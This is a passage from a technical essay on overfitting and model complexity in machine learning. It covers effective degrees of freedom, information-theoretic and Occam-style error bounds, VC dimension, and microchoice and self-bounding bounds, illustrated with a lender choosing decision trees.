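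A fitting method can also offset the effect of its own search. The lasso is a regression method that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some to zero and shrinks the rest. Its degrees of freedom equal the average number of predictors it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the extra degrees of freedom from searching. With orthonormal noise predictors, the lasso and best-subset selection can pick the same 32 of 100, but the lasso then has 32 degrees of freedom while best-subset selection has about 80.

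Decision trees do no such shrinking. Wang and colleagues estimated the degrees of freedom of regression trees, which predict the average outcome in each leaf, by simulating 100 cases at a time:

| Leaves | One input | Five inputs | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 30.1 | 35.0 |

Across a row, the tree stays the same size while the program has more inputs to choose from, and the degrees of freedom rise by more than 70%. Even with one input, a two-leaf tree uses far more degrees of freedom than the two needed for its fitted averages, because the program also searches for the best place to split. The columns are harder to interpret because a larger tree has more averages to fit and also requires more searching.

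People who choose among trees by counting parameters will therefore underestimate the gap. *A tool to determine the degrees of freedom* (2026) makes this criticism of the BIC, a standard model selection criterion, when analysts set its degrees of freedom to the number of free parameters.

The share of the total attributed to search depends partly on how that share is defined. Wang and colleagues object that Tibshirani's definition evaluates the lasso using a different procedure, which refits the chosen predictors without shrinkage, and that the definition doesn't suit trees. Their own definition attributes a different amount to search for the lasso. The total, which determines the gap, is the same under both definitions.

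### A small model with 5,630 degrees of freedom

Janson and colleagues think the name "degrees of freedom" is misleading because it suggests the size of a model. Their simplest example has two outcomes and two possible models. Each model fits one outcome perfectly and predicts zero for the other, and the program keeps the one with the smaller error. When both true averages were 10,000 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, their simulation gave about 5,630 degrees of freedom for this procedure. One would expect between 1 and 2, because the program fits one number and makes one choice, while a model free to fit both outcomes has exactly 2.

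The gap is large in absolute terms because a tiny difference in noise decides which outcome is larger, and the fitted values then jump by 10,000. But it adds only about 0.01% to the squared error, which is about 100 million because the program predicts zero for an outcome of about 10,000.

The example is contrived, but the researchers found the same pattern in a more ordinary regression with 50 cases and 15 predictors. For some subset sizes, choosing the best subset of predictors used more than 15 degrees of freedom, although fitting all 15 predictors uses exactly 15. They say they generated a few data sets before finding one that showed the effect strongly, so this one may not be typical.

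These cases count against the rule that a smaller class has a smaller gap, since the full program can return every fit that the restricted one can. They are consistent with the gap formula, and Janson and colleagues accept that effective degrees of freedom measure the gap, which is how far training error understates error on fresh outcomes. The measure doesn't show which model predicts better.

### Why a hundred trees can act simpler than one

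The same measure seemed to solve a puzzle about ensembles. Bagging grows many trees, each on a random resample of the training data, and averages their predictions. The combined model is far larger than any one tree but usually predicts better, which Domingos and others counted as evidence against the disputed razor.

Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, argued that ensembles only look complex. He took 100 noisy points from a surface that a five-leaf tree could describe perfectly, added a little more noise to the outcomes, refitted the models and recorded how far the fitted values moved. By this measure, each split added about 3.67 degrees of freedom to a single tree but 3.05 to a bag of five trees. When he added eight irrelevant inputs, the figures rose to 4.96 and 4.15. The bag was thus about a sixth simpler than one tree, and Elder concluded that Occam's razor still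 holds if complexity refers to how a modelling procedure behaves.

The reduction Elder found more likely came from the resampling than from the averaging. A typical resample leaves out more than a third of the cases, and a tree cannot fit noise in cases it wasn't trained on. Averaging adds no further reduction, because the covariance of an average is the average of the covariances, so a bag of trees has exactly the mean degrees of freedom of its members. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) confirmed this in simulations, where single trees grown on resampled data had the same degrees of freedom as ensembles of every size.

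The ensembles in these simulations still predicted better than single trees. The gap formula shows how this is possible for fresh outcomes at the same inputs. If averaging doesn't change the degrees of freedom, it doesn't change the gap between the training error and the error on fresh outcomes, so it must lower both errors by the same amount.

A more serious limit is that models with the same degrees of freedom can have different errors on new inputs. Curth and colleagues also grew trees until each of 500 training cases had its own leaf, this time without resampling. Every tree and every average of trees then reproduced the training data exactly and had 500 degrees of freedom, the same as a lookup table, but the averages had lower error on new inputs. Different trees can match a new input to different training cases, and averaging the trees smooths over several of those cases.

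So this version of effective degrees of freedom gives the same value to a useless lookup table and a good forest that fits its training data perfectly. The same problem arises with very large neural networks. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) redefines the measure for new inputs. It takes the gap between a model's training error and its error on new inputs, and compares it with the same gap for least-squares regressions of different sizes.

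### How much the output reveals about the data

Covariance suits squared error and numerical outcomes. A more general approach uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who computes many scores and reports one. If the noise in each score is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, then

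average inflation of the reported score ≤ σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the scores, in natural-logarithm units. If the analyst chose in advance, I is zero and so is the inflation. If the analyst picks the highest of m independent noise scores, I is log m. For thirty scores the limit is 2.6σ, and the actual average is 2.0σ.

When one candidate is clearly the best, the information and the inflation both fall, while the number of candidates stays the same. The information can even be zero after a very wide search. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who measures thousands of biological markers, picks the one that varies most between samples and reports its average level. For normally distributed data, the sample average is independent of the sample variance, so the reported average is unbiased no matter how many markers the researcher measured.

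Xu and Raginsky apply the idea to a whole learning program. If S is the training data and W is the hypothesis the program returns, the expected gap is at most √(2σ²·I(S;W)/n), where σ now describes the spread of the error on a single case and is at most one half for right-or-wrong predictions. When the lender's program picks the best of sixty trees on 1,000 loans, I(S;W) is at most log 60, so the expected gap is at most about 4.5 percentage points. The actual gap, for sixty equally good trees with independent scores, was about 3 points.

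For least squares, however, this limit is useless. The coefficients are an exact function of the data and can take a continuous range of values, so they contain an unlimited amount of information about the data. In *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) point out that the mutual information is then infinite, even where the true gap is close to zero. Rounding the coefficients to Xu and Raginsky's grid is one way to avoid this.

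Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed another measure in 2020. In their thought experiment, someone collects twice as many cases as the program needs, arranges them in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into the training data. The measure is how much a person who can see all the cases could learn about the tosses from the program's output. It cannot exceed one bit per pair. A lookup table that stores its training cases reaches that maximum, because its contents show which member of each pair was chosen.

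This measure still depends on the complexity of the class. For classification without noise, a program that minimizes training error over a class of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d can keep the information to about d·log n, but the best achievable error requires a limit proportional to d alone. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, reached that limit with a version of the measure based only on which cases the output gets wrong. Their program splits the training data at random into five parts, learns a classifier from each and takes a majority vote. The vote can be more complicated than any classifier in the original class, but its errors reveal less about the training data than the standard guarantee allows for a single classifier from that class.

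## Why error bounds count hypotheses

Effective degrees of freedom and mutual information generally depend on the distribution of the data, which the lender doesn't know. An older kind of guarantee requires only a count of the hypotheses the program could return. It applies to classification, so error again means the share of loans a rule gets wrong.

### The bound for a finite class

Start with a single tree h, chosen before anyone looks at the loans. Each loan is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability L_D(h), the tree's true error. The training error L_S(h) is the share of n tosses that landed on "wrong". Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that the sample flatters the tree by ε or more:

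Pr(L_D(h) ≥ L_S(h) + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

A learning program may return any tree in its class H, so the lender needs a margin that holds for all |H| trees at once. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This fact is called the *union bound*, and it gives

Pr(the sample flatters some h in H by ε or more) ≤ |H| · e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

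L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Since the inequality holds for every hypothesis in the class, it holds for the one the program returns, however the program chose it. With 1,000 loans and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| Hypotheses in the class | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 |
| 60 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.092 |
| 849 million (the lender's three-level trees) | 0.109 |
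| 2^1024 (every rule on ten yes-or-no facts) | 0.597 |

The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Even so, the last class is too large for the bound to be useful, because the bound is no lower than 0.5, the true error of guessing by coin toss.

Seldin gives an example where a class that large prevents learning. A program must predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or odd day of the month. There are 2n students, the program sees a sample of n, and its class contains all 2^(2n) ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the ID numbers. Whatever the sample, some rule fits it perfectly. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and the program can only guess about them, so its expected true error is at least a quarter. The bound's margin is above 0.83 for any n.

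The formula does not include the complexity of the individual hypotheses. The two lists of sixty trees drawn up in advance therefore get the same margin, 0.060, even though one has two leaves per tree and the other has two hundred.

### How short codes earn tighter bounds

Complexity enters once the lender stops treating all hypotheses alike. The number δ is the total risk of being misled that the lender will accept, and the proof above divides it equally, giving each tree a share of δ/|H|. Suppose the lender instead gives each hypothesis a weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1, and allows it a share of P(h)·δ. The same proof then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

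L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This is known as the Occam bound. It is connected to simplicity through codes that give each hypothesis a string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. If a hypothesis with a k-bit string gets the weight 2^(−k), the weights sum to at most 1, as the bound requires. Then ln(1/P(h)) is k·ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit of description length. On 1,000 loans, the margin is 0.070 for a hypothesis with a 10-bit string, 0.190 for 100 bits, and 0.590 for 1,000 bits.

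Seldin applies the idea to decision trees by giving trees of depth d a combined weight of 1/2^(d+1) and dividing it equally among them. For the lender's trees, this gives:

| Questions before reaching a leaf | Number of trees | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 12,960 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 849 million | 0.115 |
| 4 | about 1.25 × 10^18 | 0.155 |

The margin now works as a complexity penalty. Suppose the best trees of depth one, two and three have training errors of 17%, 14% and 12%. Adding the margins gives upper limits of 23.4%, 22.5% and 23.5% on their true errors. A lender who minimizes the limit will therefore choose the tree of depth two, although the tree of depth three fits the loans better.

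However, the penalty depends on the weights the lender chooses. Suppose the lender gives half the total weight to the seven-question tree in the old credit manual and halves all the other weights to make room. The margin for that tree is then 0.043, while the margin for the rule "nobody defaults" rises from 0.047 to 0.050. The theorem still holds, but the elaborate tree now has the tighter bound.

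The lender has to fix the weights before seeing the data, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a share of the risk that doesn't depend on the sample. If the lender first found the best-fitting tree and then gave it a weight of 1, the calculated margin would be 0.039, but it wouldn't be guaranteed to hold.

### Pearl's argument about small languages

Short codes can have large weights because there are few of them. Fewer than 2^(k+1) strings have at most k bits, so at most 1,023 hypotheses can have codes of nine bits or fewer. The finite-class bound gives the same guarantee for any other 1,023 hypotheses fixed in advance, even if each takes a million bits to write down.

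Judea Pearl made this argument in 1978. As Sterkenburg recounts, Pearl started with a language whose sentences express hypotheses and gave each sentence a complexity, such as its length or the work needed to compute its predictions. A hypothesis is as complex as the simplest sentence that expresses it. Limiting complexity leaves a smaller language, and a hypothesis that fits the data deserves more trust if it comes from a smaller language. This links simplicity to credibility, but Pearl added that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis", because any language with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

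Later papers cite Pearl's paper both for and against Occam's razor. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) lists it among works favourable to the razor, quoting Pearl's remark that the human tendency to trust simpler hypotheses receives "a qualified justification". *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) quotes Pearl's statement that no logical argument can connect simplicity with credibility. The two remarks are compatible. Someone who considers only simple hypotheses has good reason to be impressed when one fits, because there are few of them, and the same reason applies to someone who considers equally few complicated hypotheses.

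Cosma Shalizi constructed an extreme case in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all classification rules in some fixed order and considers only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of data points. For 1,000 loans there are 168 such primes. The third rule on the list already has a serial number 2,185 digits long, and nearly all the rest are far more complicated. A rule with true error q fits all 1,000 loans with probability (1 − q)^1000, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one rule with true error q or more fits them all is at most 168 · (1 − q)^1000. If one of the 168 rules fits every loan, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that its true error is below about 0.8%, although there is no reason to expect any of them to fit.

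### The Occam theorem of 1987

Blumer and colleagues turned the counting argument into a theorem about efficient learning in a 1987 paper titled *Occam's Razor*. They assumed that an unknown target rule labels every example without error. Suppose the target's description is ℓ bits long and the program receives m examples. An *Occam algorithm* must return a rule that fits all of them and has a description of at most

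ℓ^c · m^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1

An Occam algorithm must also run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The theorem is that if a class has an Occam algorithm, that algorithm learns the class to any desired accuracy, with high probability, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially.

The statistical part of the proof is short. A rule with true error of at least ε fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Fewer than 2^(ℓ^c · m^α + 1) rules are short enough for the algorithm to return. The chance that any bad rule among them fits the data is therefore less than

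2^(ℓ^c · m^α + 1) · e^(−εm)

Because α is below 1, εm eventually outgrows the exponent of 2, and the product shrinks towards zero. If α could equal 1, the program could store all m labels, and the number of possible rules would grow as fast as the evidence against bad ones.

The theorem doesn't require the returned rule to be the simplest one, or even close to it. Suppose the target is 20 bits long, with c = 1 and α = 1/2. With 10,000 examples, the program may return a rule of up to 2,000 bits, and with 95% confidence its true error is below 14%. With a million examples, it may return a rule of up to 20,000 bits, a thousand times as long as the target, and its true error is below 1.4% with the same confidence. The rule is trustworthy because it is much shorter than the million bits needed to list the labels. Blumer and colleagues allowed this leeway because, for some classes, finding the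 shortest rule that fits is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

So the theorem shows that a program can learn if it can compress its training labels enough, using a code fixed in advance. It doesn't show that the shorter of two rules with the same training error is more accurate, or that true rules tend to be short. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the passages in the 1987 paper that connect the theorem with Occam's razor are "decorative prose", meant to give context rather than make a philosophical claim.

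Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, tried to show that the same reasoning would justify the opposite preference. He proved a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches an equally small set of the *most* complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that when descriptions can be of any length, no hypothesis is the most complex. They also point out that a small set is useful only if it contains the target or something close to it. A program that starts with the shortest descriptions can keep raising the length limit until the set includes the target, without any other information about the target. If a program starts from an arbitrary set instead, we need some other reason to expect that set to contain a good rule.

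This advantage of ordering hypotheses by length is real but only practical. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that other discrete quantities with a lowest value would work in principle, and they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no evidence that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The ordering also depends on the code. Rewriting the lender's code so that the credit manual's tree takes a single bit would put that tree near the front of the list.

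### Counting labelings when the class is infinite

If the lender's records include exact incomes, even the class of rules "default if income is below t" is infinite, because t can be any number. The finite-class bound then gives an infinite margin. But many of these rules make the same predictions on a sample of 1,000 loans. If no borrower's income lies between 30,000 and 30,010, every cut-off in that range gives the same predictions for the sample and so has the same training error. The loans can be sorted by income and cut in at most 1,001 places, so the whole class produces at most 1,001 distinct *labelings*, or lists of predictions for the sample.

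Seldin explains why it is enough to count labelings of the sample. One labeling can fit the data better than another by luck, so choosing between them by fit can introduce bias. Rules that label the sample identically fit it equally well, so choosing among them adds no bias. Pearl had also noted that, strictly, his argument depended on the number of labelings rather than hypotheses.

The union bound doesn't apply directly to the labelings, because which ones are possible depends on which loans are in the sample. The usual proof therefore compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size and counts the possible labelings of the two combined. The resulting bound has the same form as before but larger constants.

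The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that a class can label in every possible way, determines how fast the number of labelings can grow. The income rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one borrower either way, but given two borrowers with different incomes, they can never predict default for the richer and repayment for the poorer. When n is at least d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most

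(en/d)^d labelings of n cases, where e ≈ 2.718

With d = 10 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 2 × 10^24, compared with roughly 10^301 possible labelings. Its logarithm, d·ln(en/d), replaces ln|H| in the bound. For a fixed d, this logarithm grows far more slowly than n, so the margin shrinks as data accumulate. If d is infinite, then for every n the class can produce all 2^n labelings of some sample of size n, and the logarithm of the number of labelings grows as fast as n does. Sterkenburg gives the general theorem that a class is learnable, whatever the source of the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

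### One parameter, infinite dimension

Counting adjustable parameters is a workable way to estimate the VC dimension for many common classes, but it can fail badly. Domingos's example is the class sign(sin(ax)), which has only one parameter, a, yet can produce any labeling of any number of cases placed at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The labeling is produced by setting a = π(1 + Σ10^i), where the sum is over each case i that should be negative.

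Suppose the first three cases should be negative, positive and negative. Then a = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π, and ax takes these values:

- 101.1π for the first case, where the sine is negative
- 10.11π for the second, where it is positive
- 1.011π for the third, where it is negative

Powers of ten from later cases add even multiples of π, which don't change the sine, and those from earlier cases add too little to change its sign. The same method works for any number of cases, so the VC dimension is infinite.

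Labeling 1,000 cases this way requires a value of a with about 1,000 digits, which store the labels much as a lookup table would. If the program stored a in 32 bits, it could return at most 2^32 rules, and the finite-class bound would give a margin of 0.112 on 1,000 loans.

A class with many parameters can also have a low VC dimension. The rule "default if income is below t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀" has ten parameters, but it can make exactly the same predictions as a rule with a single cut-off, so its VC dimension is still 1. Sterkenburg reports that Vapnik thought Occam's razor, understood as a preference for fewer free parameters, was misleading and should perhaps be discarded from the theory. Sterkenburg prefers to say that the sine class is complex because it can fit so many patterns. They disagree partly over the word "complex", but both reject the number of parameters as a general measure of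 overfitting.

### Why the margins are often too wide

All these results are upper limits, and the actual gap is often much smaller. One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, a true error of 50%. Langford points out in *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds* that this makes it loose for the low error rates people actually want. If a single tree fixed in advance gets all 1,000 loans right, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true error to 3.9% with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − q)^1000 = 0.05 for the true error q gives the exact limit, 0.3%.

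The union bound is also looser than necessary when hypotheses overlap. Langford notes that it holds however the hypotheses' errors are correlated, but it takes no advantage of the correlation. If a class contained a million copies of one tree under different names, the finite-class formula would give a margin of 0.092 instead of 0.039, although choosing among identical trees has no effect. Counting labelings removes exact duplicates, but two cut-offs that disagree about one loan in a thousand still count as two.

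The income rules show how much these losses can add up to. Suppose some cut-off separates defaulters from the rest without error, and the lender wants 95% confidence that any cut-off fitting the sample has a true error of at most 5%. A 1989 theorem by Blumer and colleagues, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis reproduce, requires about 1,280 loans for a class of VC dimension 1. A direct calculation shows that 72 are enough. A cut-off too high by more than 5% of borrowers can fit the sample only if it contains nobody from the 5% just above the true cut-off. All the bad cut-offs on that side therefore depend on the same event, so the lender must allow for two events, one on each side, instead of a thousand or more.

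Sterkenburg adds that the guarantees must hold for every possible source of data, including sources that the lender could reasonably rule out. A cleverer proof cannot remove this limitation, because the number of examples that the VC dimension requires is already the smallest, up to constant factors, that works for all sources.

A held-out set often gives a tighter bound. A tree tested once on 500 new loans has a margin of 0.055, about half the 0.109 that the finite-class bound gives the lender's three-level trees on 1,000 training loans. If the lender uses the 500 loans to choose among ten trees, the same formula applies with |H| = 10, and the margin rises to 0.073.

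## Counting a search that follows the data

On 1,000 loans, the finite-class bound gives the lender a margin of 0.109 whether the program scores all 849 million three-level trees or scores only 60 while building one greedily. Domingos objects to this heavy penalty on large classes. The lender can't replace the 849 million in the formula with 60, which would cut the greedy program's margin to 0.060, because that program uses the loans to decide which trees to score.

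### Why the visited hypotheses are too few

Suppose a program builds a rule in five steps. At each step it scores 100 ways of extending the rule and keeps the best, so it scores 500 hypotheses in total. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula for 500 hypotheses gives a margin of 0.068.

That margin isn't valid, because the union bound applies only to a list of hypotheses fixed before anyone sees the data. Only the first 100 hypotheses meet this condition. The next 100 extend whichever rule won the first step, so a different sample could have led to a different 100. A fixed list must therefore include all the extensions of every possible winner. There are 100^5 = 10^10 paths through the five steps, so the program could return up to 10^10 different rules. Using that number gives a valid margin of 0.114.

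The smaller count can be wrong by much more than this. Suppose defaults are coin tosses and the 1,024 borrower profiles are equally common. A program starts with the rule "nobody defaults" and goes through the profiles in a fixed order. For each one, it tries changing the prediction to "default" and keeps the change if the training error falls. It visits 1,025 hypotheses, and counting only those would give a margin of 0.070. But each change affects only one profile, so the program ends up with the best-fitting of all 2^1024 rules. Its training error on 1,000 loans is about 16% and its true error is 50%, a gap nearly five times that margin.

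This program scored about a thousand rules but used those scores to find the best of 2^1024 rules. The number of hypotheses visited therefore can't be the measure of search in the search explanation.

### Leaving out the unlikely paths

Counting all reachable hypotheses can overstate the search, because the 10^10 includes paths that the program would follow on hardly any sample. Freund (2000), in *Self bounding learning algorithms*, gives the example of C4.5, a greedy program for growing decision trees. If one split is far better than the rest at every step, a different training set would almost certainly produce the same tree. Freund argues that the bound should then count only one tree.

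He calls a program *self-bounding* if it returns both a hypothesis and a reliable upper limit on its true error. The program calculates the limit from its training data, so it doesn't need to set any data aside.

Freund's method applies to programs that use the data only through averages, such as the share of loans in which the borrower owns a home and defaulted. Each average has a true value under D. Choose a tolerance α, and consider every path the program could take if all its averages were within α of their true values. Let Q be the number of different averages on those paths and R the number of different hypotheses at their ends. Then the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most

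2Q · e^(−2nα²) + R · e^(−2nε²)

The term with Q limits the chance that some average is off by more than α, an error that could send the program down a path not considered. The term with R is the usual union bound, applied only to the hypotheses at the ends of the likely paths.

The lender doesn't know the true averages, but the program can follow every path consistent with averages within 2α of the observed ones. If the observed averages are all within α of the truth, these paths include all the ones that matter.

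Suppose each option's score in the five-step search is one average, and only one path survives. Then Q = 500 and R = 1. Splitting δ evenly between the two terms gives α = 0.073 and a margin of 0.043, much better than 0.114. But for only one path to survive, the winner of each step must lead every rival by more than 4α, or about 29 percentage points, because its score could be 2α too high and a rival's 2α too low. With 100,000 loans, a lead of about 3 points would be enough.

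Freund also considers a program that computes the training error of every hypothesis in its class and returns the one with the lowest. Only hypotheses whose true errors are close to the lowest in the class have a realistic chance of being returned, so R can be far smaller than the number of hypotheses visited. Counting visited hypotheses can therefore overstate the size of a search as well as understate it.

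The main drawback is that following every plausible path usually takes exponentially longer than running the original program. Freund offers a faster method for local search, in which a program repeatedly moves from its current hypothesis to a better neighbour. The method tracks only two pools of hypotheses, those that every plausible run would reach and those that some plausible run might reach. It is about as fast as the original search but gives looser limits.

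### The microchoice bound

Langford and Blum, in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, avoid the extra computation by following only the path the program actually takes. Their bound is a version of the Occam bound, with weights that come from the program's own choices. Start with the whole risk δ and divide it equally among the options at the first choice. Divide each option's share equally among the options that would follow it, and continue until every path ends in a hypothesis. If |C₁|, …, |C_d| are the numbers of options at the choices leading to h, then h receives a share of δ/(|C₁| · … · |C_d|). With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

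L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((ln|C₁| + … + ln|C_d| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Five choices, each among 100 options, give 0.114, as before. The program only records how many options it had at each step, so it doesn't have to list the 10^10 paths. The shares are valid because the program's design determines them before any data arrive.

The bound improves on the class count when some paths are shorter than others or offer fewer options. Suppose the lender removes the limit of three questions. At the top of the tree, the program has 12 options: ten questions, or stopping with a prediction of default or repayment. It has 11 options at each point on the next level, 10 on the level below, and so on. On 1,000 loans, the margins are:

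| Tree the program returns | Microchoice margin | Finite-class margin |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.052 | 0.597 |
| 1 question | 0.072 | 0.597 |
| 3 questions, two full levels | 0.099 | 0.597 |
| 7 questions, three full levels | 0.136 | 0.597 |
| 1,023 questions, the full tree | 1.02 | 0.597 |

This supports Domingos's complaint, because a program that could have built an enormous tree but stopped early gets a useful guarantee. For the full tree, the microchoice bound is worse than the class count because it counts sequences of choices separately even when they lead to trees that make identical predictions. There are about 10^902 ways to build the full tree but only about 10^308 different rules.

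The same redundancy affects a program that looks for warning signs and predicts default if a borrower shows any of them. With 100 possible signs, there are 2^100 such rules. If three signs are enough to classify all 1,000 loans correctly, the microchoice bound for perfect fits limits the true error to about 2%, compared with 7% from counting all 2^100 rules. If the program needs fifty signs, the limit rises to about 22%, because the bound separately counts the many orders in which the program could have picked the same fifty.

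The microchoice bound does not improve the result for the lender's original program, which always uses three questions before predicting. There are 10 · 9² · 8⁴ ways to choose the questions and 2⁸ ways to fill in the leaves, which multiply to the same 849 million. The greedy program therefore gets the same margin as the exhaustive one, 0.109, although it visits only 60 trees.

A choice among k options takes log₂ k bits to record, so the sum of logarithms in the bound is, up to a constant factor, the length of a record of the program's choices. Langford and Blum describe the method as using the learning program to define a language for hypotheses. A valid count of the search is therefore a description length, and larger trees get wider margins because they take more choices to build. The search and complexity explanations are nearly the same here, as they were for regression.

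They can still differ when a hypothesis is large but the program had little choice in building it. Langford and Blum give the example of a program that adjusts many parameters, adding or subtracting 1 from one of them at each step, and must obey certain constraints. If it moves into a region where the constraints forbid most changes, the program has few options at each further step, so each step adds little to the margin even though the final hypothesis has just as many parameters.

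The bound also doesn't depend on how much work the program did. If a program grows a large tree and then prunes it, Langford and Blum's margin is the same as if the program had built the smaller tree directly. The larger trees it visited don't widen the margin, because the bound already covers every tree at once.

Dividing the risk equally at each choice amounts to guessing that all options are equally likely to be chosen. Langford and Blum show that, for programs that always fit their data perfectly, the average margin is lowest when each hypothesis's weight is the probability p(h) that the program returns it. The average of ln(1/p(h)) is then the entropy of the program's output, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. For a program that makes no random choices, this entropy equals the mutual information between the training data and the output. A hypothesis that the program could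 return but almost never does therefore adds very little to the average.

Nobody can calculate p(h) without knowing D, but Langford and Blum get closer to it by combining their bound with Freund's idea. At each step, the program counts only the options that could plausibly have been chosen, and the bound gains a small extra term, ln(d + 1), for the risk of wrongly excluding an option. If only three of the 100 options are plausible at each of the five steps, the margin falls from 0.114 to 0.072. If the program can't exclude any, the margin rises slightly to 0.118. *A Microchoice Bound for Continuous-Space Classification Algorithms* (Gat, 2003) extended the approach to classifiers with continuous parameters.

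### Domingos's process-oriented evaluation

Freund, Langford and Blum calculate upper limits that hold with a stated probability. Domingos instead wanted to estimate the expected true error and use the estimate to choose between models, where a model is a group of hypotheses, such as rules of the same length. According to Scheffer's *Error Estimation and Model Selection* (1999), Domingos's 1998 method assumes that all hypotheses in a model have the same true error, which may differ between models, and that their training errors are independent. The estimate then needs only the training error of the returned hypothesis and the number of hypotheses considered.

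These assumptions make the candidates like the coin-tossing advisers, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies again, where p is the chance that one hypothesis with true error q has a training error as low as the winner's. We can then solve for the value of q that would make the observed winner typical. Suppose the winning tree gets 12% of the 1,000 loans wrong. If it was the only candidate, the estimate of its true error is 12%. If it was the best of sixty, the estimate is about 14.5%, and if it was the best of ten thousand, about 16%.

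The assumption of equal true errors is strong, because it implies that search within a model never finds a better hypothesis and that the winner's whole lead is luck. The assumption of independence also overstates the inflation when candidates make similar predictions. But a count of considered hypotheses is too low when earlier scores determine which ones the program considers next. These errors may partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to. Langford and Blum accordingly describe Domingos's methods as only "approximately" self-bounding.

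Domingos tested the method in CN2, a program that learns if-then rules. The process-oriented version was more accurate than the default version on a large majority of the datasets, with high statistical significance, and it produced simpler models. Tests on artificial data suggested the method helps most when there are many attributes, which fits the search explanation because more attributes give the program more candidates to compare. In 1999, Domingos removed the artificial assumptions and derived a simple formula for the error. The new version was as accurate as the first and produced even smaller rule sets.

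These results show that adjusting for search can improve a working program. They are weaker evidence about what causes overfitting, because the adjusted program's models were simpler as well as more accurate. A rule learner that adds conditions one at a time has considered more candidates by the time it reaches a long rule, so adjusting for search also penalizes long rules. The improvement could therefore have come from favoring simpler rules, which would fit the complexity explanation.

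Scheffer relaxed the assumption of equal true errors. He estimated how errors vary across a class by scoring randomly drawn hypotheses, then calculated the expected true error of the best-fitting hypothesis. Like the earlier model of normally distributed merits and scores, his analysis shows that enlarging the class lowers this expected error if the mix of good and bad hypotheses stays the same. The error rises when very good hypotheses become rarer, as can happen when someone adds irrelevant attributes.

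Scheffer tested this on a program that sorted texts into topics, varying the minimum number of training texts that each rule had to cover. Averaged over ten topics, error on held-out texts fell from 3.0% with a minimum of one text to 1.9% with a minimum of 20, then rose to 2.6% with a minimum of 100. His predictions also fell and then rose, with their lowest point at 30, but they were about three percentage points too high. He blamed this on assuming that different hypotheses had independent training errors. Each prediction took about two minutes, while training and testing the program took two to three hours. His method still assumed that the program returned the best-fitting hypothesis in its class, and at the time he knew of no equivalent method for greedy programs like C4.5.

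### Is the history of a search evidence?

Domingos accepted that one hypothesis has different expected errors depending on how a program found it. "I believe that this is as it should be," he wrote. The natural objection is that a tree's true error depends only on the tree and on D, so how it was found can't matter. Domingos can answer that an *expected* error reflects what someone knows about the tree, which can differ from person to person. But this doesn't settle whether the search is worth knowing about.

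A Bayesian with a complete prior doesn't need to account for the program's search when she estimates the tree's error. She begins with a probability for every distribution D that might have generated the loans. After seeing the sample S, she multiplies each probability by the chance that D would produce S, then rescales the results to sum to one. The tree's expected error is the average of L_D(h) under these revised probabilities. The search adds no information about D, because it depended on D only through S, which she has already used.

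So Domingos's two lenders, given the same loans and the same prior, should expect the same true error from their tree, although only one of them scored ten thousand trees to find it. The lender with the manual could score those trees on the same loans, so the search gives the other lender no information that the loans don't already contain.

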